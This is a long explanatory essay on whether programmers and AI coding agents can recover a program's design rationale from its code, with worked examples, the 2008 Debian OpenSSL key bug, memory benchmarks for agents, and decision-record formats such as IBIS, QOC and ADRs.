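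This argument has two difficulties. The first is that training on text may tell us little about what an agent does later with a codebase it has never seen, when it investigates a fault by running the program, guessing at the cause, testing the guess and revising it. Models also don't learn only from finished text, because developers train them on coding tasks and reward successful attempts. The second difficulty is the word "illusion". Naur knew that group A had the theory because its members spotted bad proposals and suggested better ones. If an agent did the same reliably, what further evidence would show that its theory was only apparent?

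"Reliably" matters because a fluent explanation can be false. An agent that finds the shop's delay might say that thirty seconds gives the bank's computers time to recover, which is plausible but wrong. People invent reasons too. We can test a reason from either by working out what follows from it and checking that against a new case.

In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke argues that AI agents can build theories of the programs they work on. He observes that they make working changes to codebases, and that their logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works and attempts to test them. He often races an agent to find a bug in a large codebase, and sometimes the agent wins.

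The logs are better evidence than the working changes, because Naur's complaint was that a change can work and still be wrong for the design. Goedecke acknowledges that agents might be matching patterns from similar programs, or building local theories that are good enough as long as too many don't accumulate. His own routine supports this caution. He rejects about 80 percent of what his agents produce because it doesn't reflect his mental model of the system, and only about 10 percent ends up in a pull request. That puts him in the position of group A, reviewing proposals from group B. codepoetics also compares language models to group B.

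Agents most likely build partial theories, which are better for ordinary programs than for unusual ones. They seem strongest on what a program does and how its parts connect. They are weaker on Naur's first ability where it depends on the particular bank, customers and colleagues that a program serves, because an agent knows only what someone has told it about them or let it look up.

### Agents that keep notes

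An agent may soon lose whatever theory it builds. Goedecke thinks the bigger problem is that an agent has to build its theory from scratch each time it starts. In Naur's terms, every session is an attempt by a new team to revive a dead program. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) concludes that the programmer remains entirely responsible for carrying the theory, because the model itself doesn't learn.

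By late 2026 the tools had a partial remedy. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, each session begins with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account at once), but two kinds of file carry knowledge over. People write instructions in one, and Claude writes notes in the other based on people's corrections and preferences. Both are forms of documentation, which Naur thought insufficient.

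Written notes work well for plain facts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small codebase with two interchangeable modules for checking users' identities. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Agents without a note about the approval judged the modules equally suitable, guessed, and chose the wrong one every time. Agents with a note from an earlier session never chose the wrong one, and a small model benefited as much as a leading one.

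Notes can also preserve a diagnosis. In an experiment reported in *Stratum* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026), one model investigated eight real bugs and wrote down what it found. A smaller model with no memory of that work then investigated the same bugs. It named the file responsible in 21 of 24 trials with the notes and in 6 of 24 without them. But the notes were about those same bugs, so the second model mostly had to find the answer in them and trust it.

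Naur's step 3 is harder because it requires seeing how a *new* demand resembles old ones. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. An agent worked through earlier tasks from a codebase in order, while one of five memory systems recorded its experience, and then attempted a later task. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, its success rate was 35.3 percent without memory and at most 42.6 percent with it. In 115 runs, however, memory caused the agent to fail tasks that it otherwise always solved. Most often the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, sometimes after correctly identifying the files to change. It tended to follow the remembered solution without checking whether it suited the new task.

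Agents that received the full record of their earlier work, instead of a summary, needed about a third fewer steps than agents with no memory. The full record probably helped because it included failed attempts and the order of events, which summaries leave out. This mildly supports Naur, since condensing experience into documents lost something useful, but it also counts somewhat against him because the lost information had been recorded as text.

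The results in *VibeMemBench* (2026) are less encouraging. It used 111 tasks on which a piece of earlier experience had already helped one model. Given the same experience, four of five other models improved by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. When existing memory systems had to find useful experience, 11 of 12 combinations of model and system did no better than the model without memory.

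Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, takes the opposite view to Naur and proposes a different remedy. He argues that if agents keep nothing in mind between sessions, the knowledge should be stored outside minds, mainly in code that a machine can check by running it. His example is a program that calculates radiation doses. It contains a number measured on one treatment machine and a test that repeats the measurement and fails if the machine's output has drifted. The shop could similarly write a test that attempts two charges against the bank's trial system, if the bank offers one that enforces the fraud rule. Ruth's change would have failed that test at once. The test would preserve a fact about the bank, and a comment would preserve the reason, but neither would help anyone judge whether an unfamiliar proposal fits the design.

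The memory experiments have a similar gap. They used a handful of models, not always the strongest of late 2026, and scored agents on whether they found the right module or file or passed tests. Group B's proposals might also have scored well on these measures. A closer test of Naur's claim would give an agent another team's codebase and notes, along with several years' worth of requests, and have the original designers judge each change.

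## What can and cannot be learned from source code alone

A programmer or agent taking over another team's codebase starts from the source code. How much they can learn from it depends on what they want to understand. Understanding a codebase may mean being able to predict what it will do, explain how it does it, say why it is built that way, or change it without breaking anything people rely on.

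Naur's test covered explaining, justifying and modifying a program, but not predicting its behaviour. People often have some of these four abilities without the others. A clerk who has used a booking program for years may predict its behaviour very well without having seen its code. A new programmer may be able to trace every step of a calculation but not know why the company wants it.

### Predicting what a program will do

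A program's behaviour depends on its code, the rules of its programming language and the environment it runs in. Someone who knew all three could in principle work through the program by hand and get the same result as the computer. But this is slow and covers only one input at a time. People usually want to know something about every possible input, such as whether a program could ever charge a customer twice.

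There is a mathematical limit on answering such questions, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. Rice's theorem is about properties of what programs do, as opposed to what their text looks like, and it applies to any such property that some programs have and others lack. For each of these properties, no procedure can take any program whatever and always give a correct yes or no. The proof for double charging goes like this:

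1. Suppose someone builds a checker that correctly reports, for any program, whether it will ever charge a customer twice.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program Q that runs P in isolation, where P can't charge anybody, and then charges a customer twice if P ever finishes.
3. Q charges a customer twice if P finishes, and never does if P runs forever.
4. So anyone who wants to know whether P finishes can give Q to the checker.
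5. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it finishes. If there were one, someone could write a program that asks the procedure about itself and then does the opposite.
6. So the checker can't exist.

This rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can still understand particular ones. If a program has no loops and only one line that charges a card, a reader can see that a single run won't charge twice. Programmers mostly try to write code that others can follow, and Q is very different from such code. Toolmakers work within the theorem's limit by accepting some wrong or missing answers. A tool might flag every program that could charge twice along with some that couldn't, or it might sometimes return "don't know". The theorem limits AI systems in the same way as people. It assumes a computer with unlimited memory, but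 real computers have so many possible states that checking them all is infeasible.

More commonly, a program's behavior depends on an environment that the source code doesn't fully describe. Operators often keep some settings, such as passwords and switches for new features, only on the machines that run the program. The code also doesn't show what data the program will receive. A program that multiplies every price by 100 to convert it to cents works for dollars, but it may charge a hundred times too much if someone orders in yen, which has no cents. Timing can also change the result, since two customers may each find one ticket left at the same instant and both buy it. The processor can matter too, because a `long` integer in C has 32 bits on some machines and 64 on others, so the same calculation can overflow on one and not the other.

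A program's environment also includes other people's software. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to OkHttp, a library that many Android apps use to fetch data from the web. Its developers dropped a feature for negotiating encrypted connections because a fault in Android 4.4 could crash apps that used the feature. OkHttp's own code was fine, and nobody could have predicted the crash from reading it without knowing about the fault in Android.

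### Explaining how it works

To explain how a program produces its behaviour, a reader has to trace which parts call which and what data passes between them. Nearly all of that is in the source code, and AI agents are good at finding it. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed the comments, documentation and change history from ten well-known Python projects. Four models, working as agents, then answered 528 questions meant to be answerable from the remaining code, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.857 with the stripped code and 0.864 with everything restored. The models still scored 0.500 without any access to the projects, because they had learned a good deal about such popular software in training.

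The researchers also wrote 100 questions meant to need the documentation. The average score fell only from 0.931 with documentation to 0.860 without it, but a third of each mark was for mentioning specific files and functions, which agents with access to the code nearly always did. Without that third, the score of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four agents, falls from 0.93 to 0.81 when the documentation is removed. No human checked the marking. The stripped code also kept its names, and a function called `validate_email_format` hardly needs a comment.

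### Saying why: seventy seconds

The next example is invented, like Ruth's shop, but a wrong change to it does more damage. A ticket agency has a payment service containing these steps:

```
reply = bank.charge(order)
if no reply arrives:
    wait 70 seconds
    reply = bank.charge(order)
```

If the agency receives no reply, its request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have taken the money and the reply got lost. The bank protects customers from duplicate charges by comparing each new charge with earlier charges for the same order, but a charge can take up to 60 seconds to appear on the list it uses for this. The bank may therefore treat a charge repeated after 5 seconds as a new one. If the agency waits 70 seconds, which includes a ten-second safety margin, the bank recognizes the duplicate, discards it and confirms the original payment.

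A reader of the code can predict that the service will try again after 70 seconds, and can explain how. But the code doesn't show why the wait is 70 seconds, just as it didn't show the reason for Ruth's 30 seconds. The line would be the same whether the bank limits how often the agency may contact it or a programmer guessed. Cutting the wait to 5 seconds is an improvement if the number was a guess, but it takes money from customers if the bank's list is the reason. Nobody who sees only the code can reliably give the right advice, however clever they are.

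This limit is different from Rice's theorem, which is about behaviour that the code determines but that no general method can always work out. The bank's rule isn't in the code. A good reader can still get a useful hint from the code, because 70 is an unusual number to choose, and 60 plus a margin suggests that something takes a minute.

Some reasons are visible in the code. If a program checks that a number isn't zero before dividing by it, the reason for the check is plain. This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the ticket agency example. Zhang and colleagues expected "why" questions to suffer most from the loss of documentation, but among the 528 questions their average fell only from 0.840 to 0.837. However, the researchers had used a model to remove from the reference answers anything a reader could learn only from documentation. If one of the projects had contained the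 agency's wait, the model would have deleted the bank's rule from the reference answer.

*SWE-QA* (2025), an earlier set of questions about whole codebases, gives a similar impression. Six models averaged 71.5 points on questions about design rationale and 68.6 on questions about how a system was designed, but they had the documentation. Models may also remember public discussions of famous projects, which they couldn't do for a private company's payment service. In Zhang and colleagues' study, "why" questions had the highest scores when the models couldn't see the code.

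### Changing it without breaking what people rely on

Suppose customers of the ticket agency complain about the wait, and an agent or a programmer changes 70 to 5. In one of the tests, a simulated bank accepts a charge and loses the reply, and the test checks that the customer has paid only once. But the simulated bank lists every charge immediately, so it catches a duplicate however short the delay. The change passes this test and all the others.

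Suppose the agency makes 100,000 charges a day and one reply in 2,000 goes missing. If the bank has already taken the money in half of those cases, about 25 customers a day pay twice. Trying the change on one percent of customers first would produce only about one such case every four days. The agency's own records won't help much either, because they contain a missing reply followed by a successful charge, as they did before the change. The extra payment appears only in the bank's records and on the customer's statement.

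To avoid this mistake, the person making the change has to know the bank's rule, but not that it was the original reason for the number. Changing code safely is therefore easier in one way than fully justifying it, but harder in another, because a program's users may rely on things its programmers had no reason for.

Suppose a payment service lists a customer's past payments on request, newest first, though nobody has promised that order. A travel company writes a program that refunds the first payment on the list. If the service later stores payments differently and the oldest comes first, the program will refund the wrong ones, although every promise about the service still holds.

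Programmers call this Hyrum's law. Once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it observably does, whatever its makers promised. Users can depend on a program's speed, or on its bugs. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, noticed the pattern when even simple changes to shared code caused failures in distant systems. In a single codebase like Google's, an engineer can at least search for the other programs that call the one they are changing. The agency can't search the travel company's code, and may not know that the refund program exists.

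The law is a rule of thumb, and it is overstated for programs with few users. Designers can also work against it. Go's designers, for example, made the language vary the order in which a program goes through certain collections of data, so that nobody comes to rely on one order.

### Two identical lines in OpenSSL

In May 2008 Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a version of Linux, announced that its systems had been generating guessable cryptographic keys since September 2006. The cause was its own change to OpenSSL, a package of encryption code that many other programs use.

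OpenSSL keeps a pool of unpredictable data from which it calculates random numbers. The file that managed the pool contained this line in two places:

`MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`

The instruction mixes the contents of `buf`, a piece of memory, into the pool. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) compares the two places where it appeared. Line 247 was in the function that adds new data to the pool, including the unpredictable data that the operating system supplies. Line 467 was in the function that gives out random numbers, which mixed whatever was already in the caller's memory into the pool before filling that memory with random bytes. Removing line 467 did almost no harm, but removing line 247 kept practically all unpredictable data out of the pool.

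Both lines caused warnings from Valgrind, a tool that reports when a program uses memory before putting anything in it. This is normally a mistake, but OpenSSL's developers did it on purpose. *The perils of security tools* quotes one of them, Ben Laurie, explaining afterwards that adding such memory could do no harm "and might do some good". The developers hadn't written this reason in the code, but they had made line 467 optional for people using Purify, a similar tool, with the comment "purify complains". It was natural to think that an identical line was optional too.

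According to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008), a Debian maintainer then asked on OpenSSL's mailing list about removing both lines, and admitted to having "no idea what effect this really has" on the random number generator. The maintainer quoted the lines but not the names of the functions around them. Someone who appeared to be an OpenSSL developer replied that the lines added "not much" unpredictability, and favoured removing them if that helped with debugging. A reader of Cox's article pointed out that this might have meant removing them temporarily while looking for bugs, and Cox agreed that this reading was possible.

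After the change, the only thing that varied between runs was the process ID, a number the operating system assigns to each running program. Debian calculated that this left 32,767 possible streams of random numbers on any one type of machine. The streams differed between three types of machine, depending on the order in which the processor stored bytes and the size of a `long`, so there were 98,301 in all. An attacker who knew the type of machine and the kind of key could try every possibility.

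Tests were unlikely to catch this. The function with line 247 still increased its running estimate of how much unpredictable data it had received, so OpenSSL's check for a shortage passed. Any single stream also looked random, but two people might get the same one. If all process IDs were equally likely, a little over 200 keys from different machines would give an even chance that two were identical, but finding the match required comparing the keys. Luciano Bello, who found the fault, reportedly noticed duplicates while generating a large number of primes.

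Keys from the faulty version stayed in use long after the bug was fixed. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (Böck, 2024) examined 355,055 keys that organisations used to sign their email and found that 855 came from that version. OpenSSL's developers eventually added a comment explaining the use of uninitialised memory, and it appears in a Debian patch from 2010. They put the comment beside the optional line, which Debian could safely remove.

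Knowledge missing from the code was only part of the cause. The code did not record the reason for using uninitialised memory, and knowing it might have stopped the maintainer from treating the warnings as a bug. But anyone could have learned the effect of line 247 from the code by following the operating system's random data from where OpenSSL reads it to that line, where it enters the pool.

### How much a patient reader can recover

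So the Debian case partly supports the view that a patient reader can work out most of what matters. There is a good argument for that view, since programmers rarely have only the code. The ticket agency's commit history might show that the wait was raised from 10 seconds to 70 a week after a burst of complaints about double payments. Somebody may have quoted the bank in an issue thread (an online discussion of a reported problem). The test for a lost reply is also a clue to what worried its author.

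If all of these fail and the bank offers a trial system, the reader can experiment by sending duplicate charges 5, 30, 59 and 61 seconds apart and seeing which ones it accepts. This could reveal the rule even if everybody who knew it had left and nobody had written it down. The programmer would also learn what they need to know to change the number safely, whatever the original reason for it was. A person couldn't investigate every line of a large system this way, but an agent can read every commit and thread, and run experiments all night.

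This is probably right about a great deal of ordinary code, but agents may not understand everything they can read. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*. They used CABRA, a system that generates programs and editing tasks from scratch so that researchers can vary one source of difficulty at a time. It produced 6,840 tasks, such as deleting functions that the program never uses or passing a new value down a chain of functions. The researchers made the tasks harder by increasing one of four quantities from 5 to 200: functions to edit, irrelevant functions to search through, steps of calculation to follow, or instructions to obey.

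Eight language models without tools did worse as the tasks grew. Six agents used search tools and wrote small programs to trace the code, which kept them nearly perfect on everything except the longest lists of instructions. On the largest of the other tasks, an agent built on a small model, GPT-5.4 Mini, did better than larger models without tools.

The researchers then designed a task that is hard to hand over to a tool. Each agent received two classes (units of code that group related functions) of up to 200 lines each. The classes did the same calculations except in a few lines, but the shared parts looked different because the researchers had renamed variables, reordered lines and rearranged the algebra. The agent had to move everything equivalent into a common parent class and leave only the real differences behind. Accuracy fell as the classes grew longer. The merged code still worked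 in more than 90 percent of cases, but the agents often left too much code around a one-line difference. They improved most when the researchers stopped renaming the variables, so they had probably been relying on names to judge what the code did.

OpenSSL presented the opposite problem, since two lines looked the same but did different things. A reader who relies on appearances could easily confuse them. But tracing the calls that led to each line would distinguish them, and the agents were very good at tracing. CABRA's programs were also random arithmetic with no purpose, so they lacked most of the clues in real code. Stronger models have appeared since the tests.

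The evidence from real software is weaker. Balepur and colleagues looked at older agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in public Python projects. They found a correlation of −0.20 between how often an agent read or analysed code and whether it succeeded, so agents that did more reading and analysis failed slightly more often. The amount of reading and analysis accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in success. The number of lines edited had a slightly weaker correlation with success, at −0.16. Hard tasks may require more reading and also cause more failures. The claim in the paper's title therefore rests mostly on the merging task.

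Experiments may also miss problems. Somebody has to suspect a problem at the bank before testing for it, and the bank's trial system may be as tolerant of errors as the agency's simulated one. A gradual release is also an experiment, but it reveals crashes much better than it reveals second payments that are missing from the agency's own records.

The written record also has gaps. Sun and colleagues studied 63 commits from five well-known Java projects, together with the linked discussions, reviews and comments. Two people read every sentence, looking for nine kinds of reason. They found the goal of the change for 61 of the commits, but the need behind it for only 34 and the rejected alternatives for 9. They found no constraints, meaning limits on how the developers could make the change, like the agency's 60-second rule.

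The researchers also built a tool, Argus, that uses a language model to collect and summarize such reasons. It found 93 percent of the relevant sentences, but only about half of the sentences it picked were relevant. For OkHttp, it pieced together the crash, the fault in Android and the workarounds developers had considered, none of which were in the commit message. Such a tool makes scattered reasons much easier to find, but only if somebody wrote them down, and teams have tried various formats to encourage this. The count of 63 commits may be somewhat too pessimistic, because it covered only stated reasons, and a good reader can infer more. It also left out chat and mailing lists, including the one where the Debian maintainer asked about the two lines.

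## Design rationale and the attempts to write it down

A team could save later programmers much of this searching by writing down its reasons when it makes a decision. Design rationale means the reasons for a design choice, including the alternatives the designers rejected and the constraints that ruled them out. For the ticket agency's 70-second wait, it includes the bank's slow list of charges and whatever else the programmers tried or considered.

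Unlike design rationale, a specification states what a program should do, such as "charge each order at most once". The agency could meet that requirement in several ways, and the specification doesn't explain why it chose this one. A user manual explains how to use the program, and might warn customers not to press "Pay" twice. A comment is any note in the source code, so it may or may not contain rationale. "Wait before trying again" only repeats the code, while "the bank can take 60 seconds to list a charge" gives a reason.

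Nobody can record the full rationale for a design. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) point out in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* that designers make some decisions without conscious thought while they are building. Many other decisions are too trivial to be worth the time it would take to record them.

### Three ways to record a decision

Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel introduced one of the earliest methods, the issue-based information system (IBIS), in 1970. Rittel thought that design problems have no objective criteria for settling disagreements, so designers should argue openly and record their arguments. As Fischer and colleagues describe it, people using IBIS write down a question (an issue), the proposed answers (positions), and the arguments for and against each. They then record which answer they chose and map the issue's links to other issues, such as "more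 general than" or "replaces".

During the 1970s, well-funded projects tried IBIS at the United Nations, the West German parliament and several other public bodies, but none got past the pilot stage. Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, thought IBIS lacked two things designers need. It could not show that the answer to one question depended on the answer to another, and it left out questions that nobody had argued about. Both gaps would matter at the ticket agency, where the length of the wait depends on the choice of bank, and perhaps nobody ever debated that choice. McCall's method, PHI, covered every design question and linked each one to the questions its answer would influence.

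In 1991 MacLean, Young and colleagues, in *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, described a more compact notation, known as QOC. Designers write down a question, the options for answering it and the criteria for comparing them, then mark how each option does on each criterion. For the agency, the question might be what to do when the bank doesn't reply:

| Option | Nobody pays twice | Short wait | Everyone who paid gets a ticket |
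|---|---|---|---|
| Charge again after 5 seconds | no | yes | yes |
| Charge again after 70 seconds | yes | no | yes |
| Cancel the order | yes | yes | no |

IBIS users write down a discussion as it happens. *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, as summarized on AcaWiki, presents its QOC notation as a way to condense such a history into its most important points. Designers can therefore add an option or criterion that nobody thought of during the discussion.

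Programmers are more likely to know the architecture decision record, which Michael Nygard popularized in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011). Nygard worried that newcomers who don't understand a decision can only accept or reverse it blindly, and that a team that accepts too many such decisions becomes afraid to change anything. He proposed that the team write a numbered text file of one or two pages for each important decision and keep it in the codebase. Each file has a title and sections for context, decision, status and consequences. If the team reverses a decision, it keeps the file and marks it as superseded.

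A record for the 70-second wait could be much shorter than a page:

```
ADR 14: Wait 70 seconds before repeating a charge

Status: Accepted

Context: When the bank's reply gets lost, we can't tell whether the customer has paid. The bank discards a repeated charge only if the first one is already on its list, and a charge can take 60 seconds to appear there. We used to wait 10 seconds before retrying, and some customers paid twice.

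We decided to wait 70 seconds, the bank's 60 plus a margin of 10. We rejected cancelling the order because the customer may already have paid for it.

Consequences: Some customers wait over a minute. Anyone who
shortens the wait must first ask the bank for its current limit.
Our simulated bank lists charges at once, so the tests won't
catch a mistake.
```

A programmer who reads this record before shortening the wait knows whom to ask and why a passing test doesn't show that the change is safe. If the bank has since cut its delay to 5 seconds, the programmer can safely cut the wait to 15. Without the record, they would have to search old messages and experiment on the bank's trial system, or they might guess. But someone who goes straight to the number 70 in the code won't see the record unless a comment there points to it.

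### Faking a rational design

ADR 14 is probably tidier than what happened. The programmers may have tried 30 seconds and then 45 before anyone learned about the bank's list. In 1986 Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, argued that documentation should be tidy in this way. (Their subtitle is "How and why to fake it".)

Parnas and Clements explain why nobody designs software in a fully rational order. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers discover important facts only after they have started building, and companies reuse old software that doesn't quite fit because it is cheaper. Parnas and Clements nevertheless advise a team to write the documents it would have produced if it had worked rationally. These cover, in order, the requirements, the division into modules (parts that people can work on separately), and the details of each module. When the team finds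 a mistake, it corrects the document containing it and every later one that depends on it, as if the corrected design had been the original.

Mathematicians do much the same. Their first proof of a theorem is often long and convoluted, but they publish a simpler one because readers want to know whether the theorem is true, not relive its discovery. Parnas and Clements depart from the ideal in one respect, by recording every alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons, because maintainers will wonder about the same alternatives years later.

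Their evidence is a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft. Years after it was written, testers still used it to choose their tests, and programmers used it to describe what a change must not alter. Careful documentation can therefore stay useful for years, but this document came from a demonstration of the method, and an ordinary company might not be willing to pay for the same care.

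A faked history is false, but a reason that played no part in the original decision can still justify it. Suppose the programmers arrived at 70 by trial and error and only later found out about the bank's list. ADR 14 would then be wrong about how they chose the number, but it would protect customers just as well. If the programmers instead wrote that the bank limits how often the agency may contact it, they would be wrong about the bank, and someone could lose money by relying on the record. Faking is therefore safe as long as the writers change only the order of events. Parnas and Clements do ask writers to mark missing information as missing.

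### Why teams stop writing

The person who records a reason rarely benefits from it. Fischer and colleagues saw this when they tested PHI with MIKROPLIS, a computer system for storing issues and arguments. They report that a physician hired to test it full time produced the equivalent of 500 single-spaced pages on health care policy in eleven weeks, but the physician's goal was to write those pages. Many people who were trying to design something else decided that the work took more effort than its immediate benefits justified.

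Students reacted similarly in 1985, when McCall asked two classes of about twenty to record their reasons while designing a shopping centre. They did this well until they began drawing the buildings, when it became practically impossible to get them to keep recording. McCall later had two other students document a housing project in a class taught by a well-known architect, without telling them what he expected. The record again stopped soon after the drawing started, because the designers became unable or unwilling to talk. These were students of building design, but programmers in the middle of a difficult change may be just as reluctant to stop and write.

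Suppose recording the reason for a design decision takes 15 minutes and would save a later programmer an eight-hour day of investigation. The company can expect to save time if the chance that somebody will need the record is more than 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. But the programmer who writes it saves time only if they expect to need it themselves, which they won't if they remember the reason or plan to change jobs. The company also can't easily predict which records have more than a 3 percent chance of being needed, and if it asks for a record of every decision, most of the effort may be wasted.

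Parnas and Clements tried to make documents useful to the people writing them. On their projects, nobody considers a decision made until it is in the documents, and the designers consult them throughout the work. Parnas and Clements also explain that documentation written at the end tends to be poor because the writers have lived with the system for so long that they take its major decisions for granted and describe small details they are afraid of forgetting.

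Rejected options are especially easy to lose, because the finished code usually shows no sign of them. Even when someone writes them down, a later reader may struggle to find them. Sun and colleagues found that developers left fragments of their goals, needs and alternatives across issue threads, pull requests and code reviews. Nygard's format doesn't help much, since it has no heading for rejected options. ADR 14 mentions one under "Decision" only because its writer thought to include it.

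Records also go out of date. If the bank changes its delay, ADR 14 becomes wrong, and no failing test will warn the team. Nygard thought that teams never keep large documents up to date and that small ones "have at least a chance". Parnas and Clements wanted programmers to correct every affected document whenever they change the code. That would work if people did it, but it adds to the work that discourages them from writing records.

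*Context Matters* (2026) cites a study by Buchgeher and others of over 900 codebases on GitHub. The number of projects starting to keep decision records was rising, but about half of those studied had fewer than five records. Many teams have probably tried the practice and dropped it, although some small projects may have had only a few decisions worth recording. In projects that kept up their records, several people usually shared the work. These counts don't show whether anyone read the records or whether they were still accurate.

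Nygard reports that six to ten developers had joined projects that used the records, and that all of them appreciated the context the records gave. But his company had been using the format for only about three months, and he was promoting it.

### An outdated wiki at Amazon

An outdated page does little harm if nobody opens it, but AI tools can search far more of a company's old pages than its engineers would. Amazon said that one such page contributed to a failure there in early 2026.

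*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, said the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and named Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as part of the cause. On 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details for about six hours. NDTV reported that this outage caused 6.3 million lost orders and that someone had deployed a change without following the formal process for documenting and approving it. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

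On 10 March, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, devoted a weekly operations meeting to the problems and asked staff to attend. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. According to the newspaper, Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that the reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions.

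Amazon disputed much of this in a public statement. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon considered the cause unrelated to AI, and blamed its own systems for letting one team's error spread further than it should have. It denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and said its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, was not involved. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

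The two sides contradict each other about senior sign-off, but some other reported measures are compatible with Amazon's denial. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, under which two people must review every change, whether or not AI helped make it. Amazon's statement doesn't identify the incident that involved the wiki, so outsiders can't tell whether it was the one on 2 March or how many orders were lost as a result.

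Amazon was urging its engineers to use AI, which gave it a reason to blame an old page and a human mistake. But even if Amazon's account is right, the AI tool made the old page more dangerous. An engineer who opens a wiki page can check its date or notice that it mentions a retired system, while someone who gets only the tool's answer may see neither. Nygard's "superseded" label would help a tool skip old records if someone had remembered to add it.

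### Cheaper records

AI also makes records easier to write. In a focus group reported in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), software architects said they already use AI to generate decision records, though they insisted on human judgment for the reasons behind the decisions.

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes that coding agents should record their reasons in every commit message. He calls the reasoning that teams normally discard the "Decision Shadow"; other writers call a shortage of recorded reasons intent debt. His format uses Git trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a commit message that programs can search. Unlike a context file, which gives agents general instructions about a codebase, each Lore message belongs to one change. For the ticket agency, it might look like this:

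```
Stop charging customers twice when the bank's reply gets lost

Constraint: The bank can take 60 seconds to list a charge
Rejected: Retry after 10 seconds | some customers paid twice
Directive: Do not shorten without asking the bank for its limit
Not-tested: The real bank's check for duplicate charges
```

Other trailers record how confident the author is, how much of the system the change could affect and how hard it would be to undo. Before editing a file, an agent would run a command that lists all earlier decisions about it, to learn which approaches others had rejected.

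Stetsenko's main argument is that an agent that has just made a change can record the rationale with almost no extra effort, because it still has the constraints and rejected alternatives in its context. People would only have to review what it wrote. This would remove much of the old conflict between writer and reader, but an agent can record only the information it has. If a programmer types "change the wait to 70 seconds" and doesn't mention the bank, the agent can't record the real reason for the change.

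Lore also differs from Parnas and Clements's approach in that they wanted documents that always describe the current design, whereas Lore uses commit messages, which stay in the history permanently. Stetsenko counts this as an advantage, because a message can't get out of sync with the code change it describes. But it can become outdated when something outside the code changes. If the bank shortens its delay, for example, the message will still give the old figure of 60 seconds. He proposes a command for finding constraints that may be out of date, but it couldn't detect a change at the bank unless someone had recorded it.

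He concedes that people may approve poor messages without reading them properly, and that decision records remain better for choices affecting many parts of a system. He has not yet tested Lore, but he suggests comparing two teams on the same project for six months and measuring, among other things, how often agents propose something the team has already rejected.

Another project, git-ai, keeps the whole conversation between programmer and agent and links it to the resulting lines of code. Stetsenko prefers a dozen trailers, because a conversation about one feature can be very long and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. But such a summary may leave out a remark that later turns out to matter.

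### Recovered and invented reasons

Most existing code has no such records, so companies may ask a model to work out the reasons afterwards. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) compared models' arguments for design decisions with those of human experts. The experts gave an average of 1.98 arguments per decision. The models gave between 4.55 and 5.77, depending on the prompt, and these included most of the experts' arguments. But fewer than 30% of the models' arguments matched an expert's.

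That figure looks worse than it is. If a model gives 5.77 arguments on average and an expert gives 1.98, only about a third of the model's arguments can match the expert's, even if the model finds every argument the expert gave. The unmatched arguments may also be true, and the researchers thought these could help architects see a decision from other angles. In one case, a model added that the design separated concerns and was easy to test and reuse.

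Such arguments may be sound justifications, but they are not a reliable record of why people made the decision. They are also general enough to fit many designs. A programmer who wants to know whether something is now safe to change needs the particular constraint, like the bank's 60 seconds, and can easily miss it in a list of general advantages.

Argus, the tool that Sun and colleagues built to collect reasons from a project's records, is less exposed to this problem because it starts from what people wrote. Developers who tried it found that its summaries helped them understand why others had made a change, and thought the summaries would be useful in code review and debugging. But a plausible false reason can also make someone feel that they understand. To find out how often models invent reasons, researchers could take decisions whose reasons they know, remove every trace of the reason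 from half of the projects' records, and ask a model to explain every decision. For the half without a trace, the correct answer would be that the reason can't be determined from the records.

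## Institutional memory and what is lost when people leave

Institutional memory is what an organisation can still find out from its people and records about how and why it built its systems. Even if nobody at the ticket agency had written ADR 14, the programmer who chose the 70-second wait might remember the reason for it, or a colleague might remember which programmer dealt with the bank.

Institutional memory includes what individuals know and knowledge of whom to ask, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory in the 1980s. If everyone in a group remembers who knows what, each member can use knowledge that only one of them has. The rest is in records that people can find.

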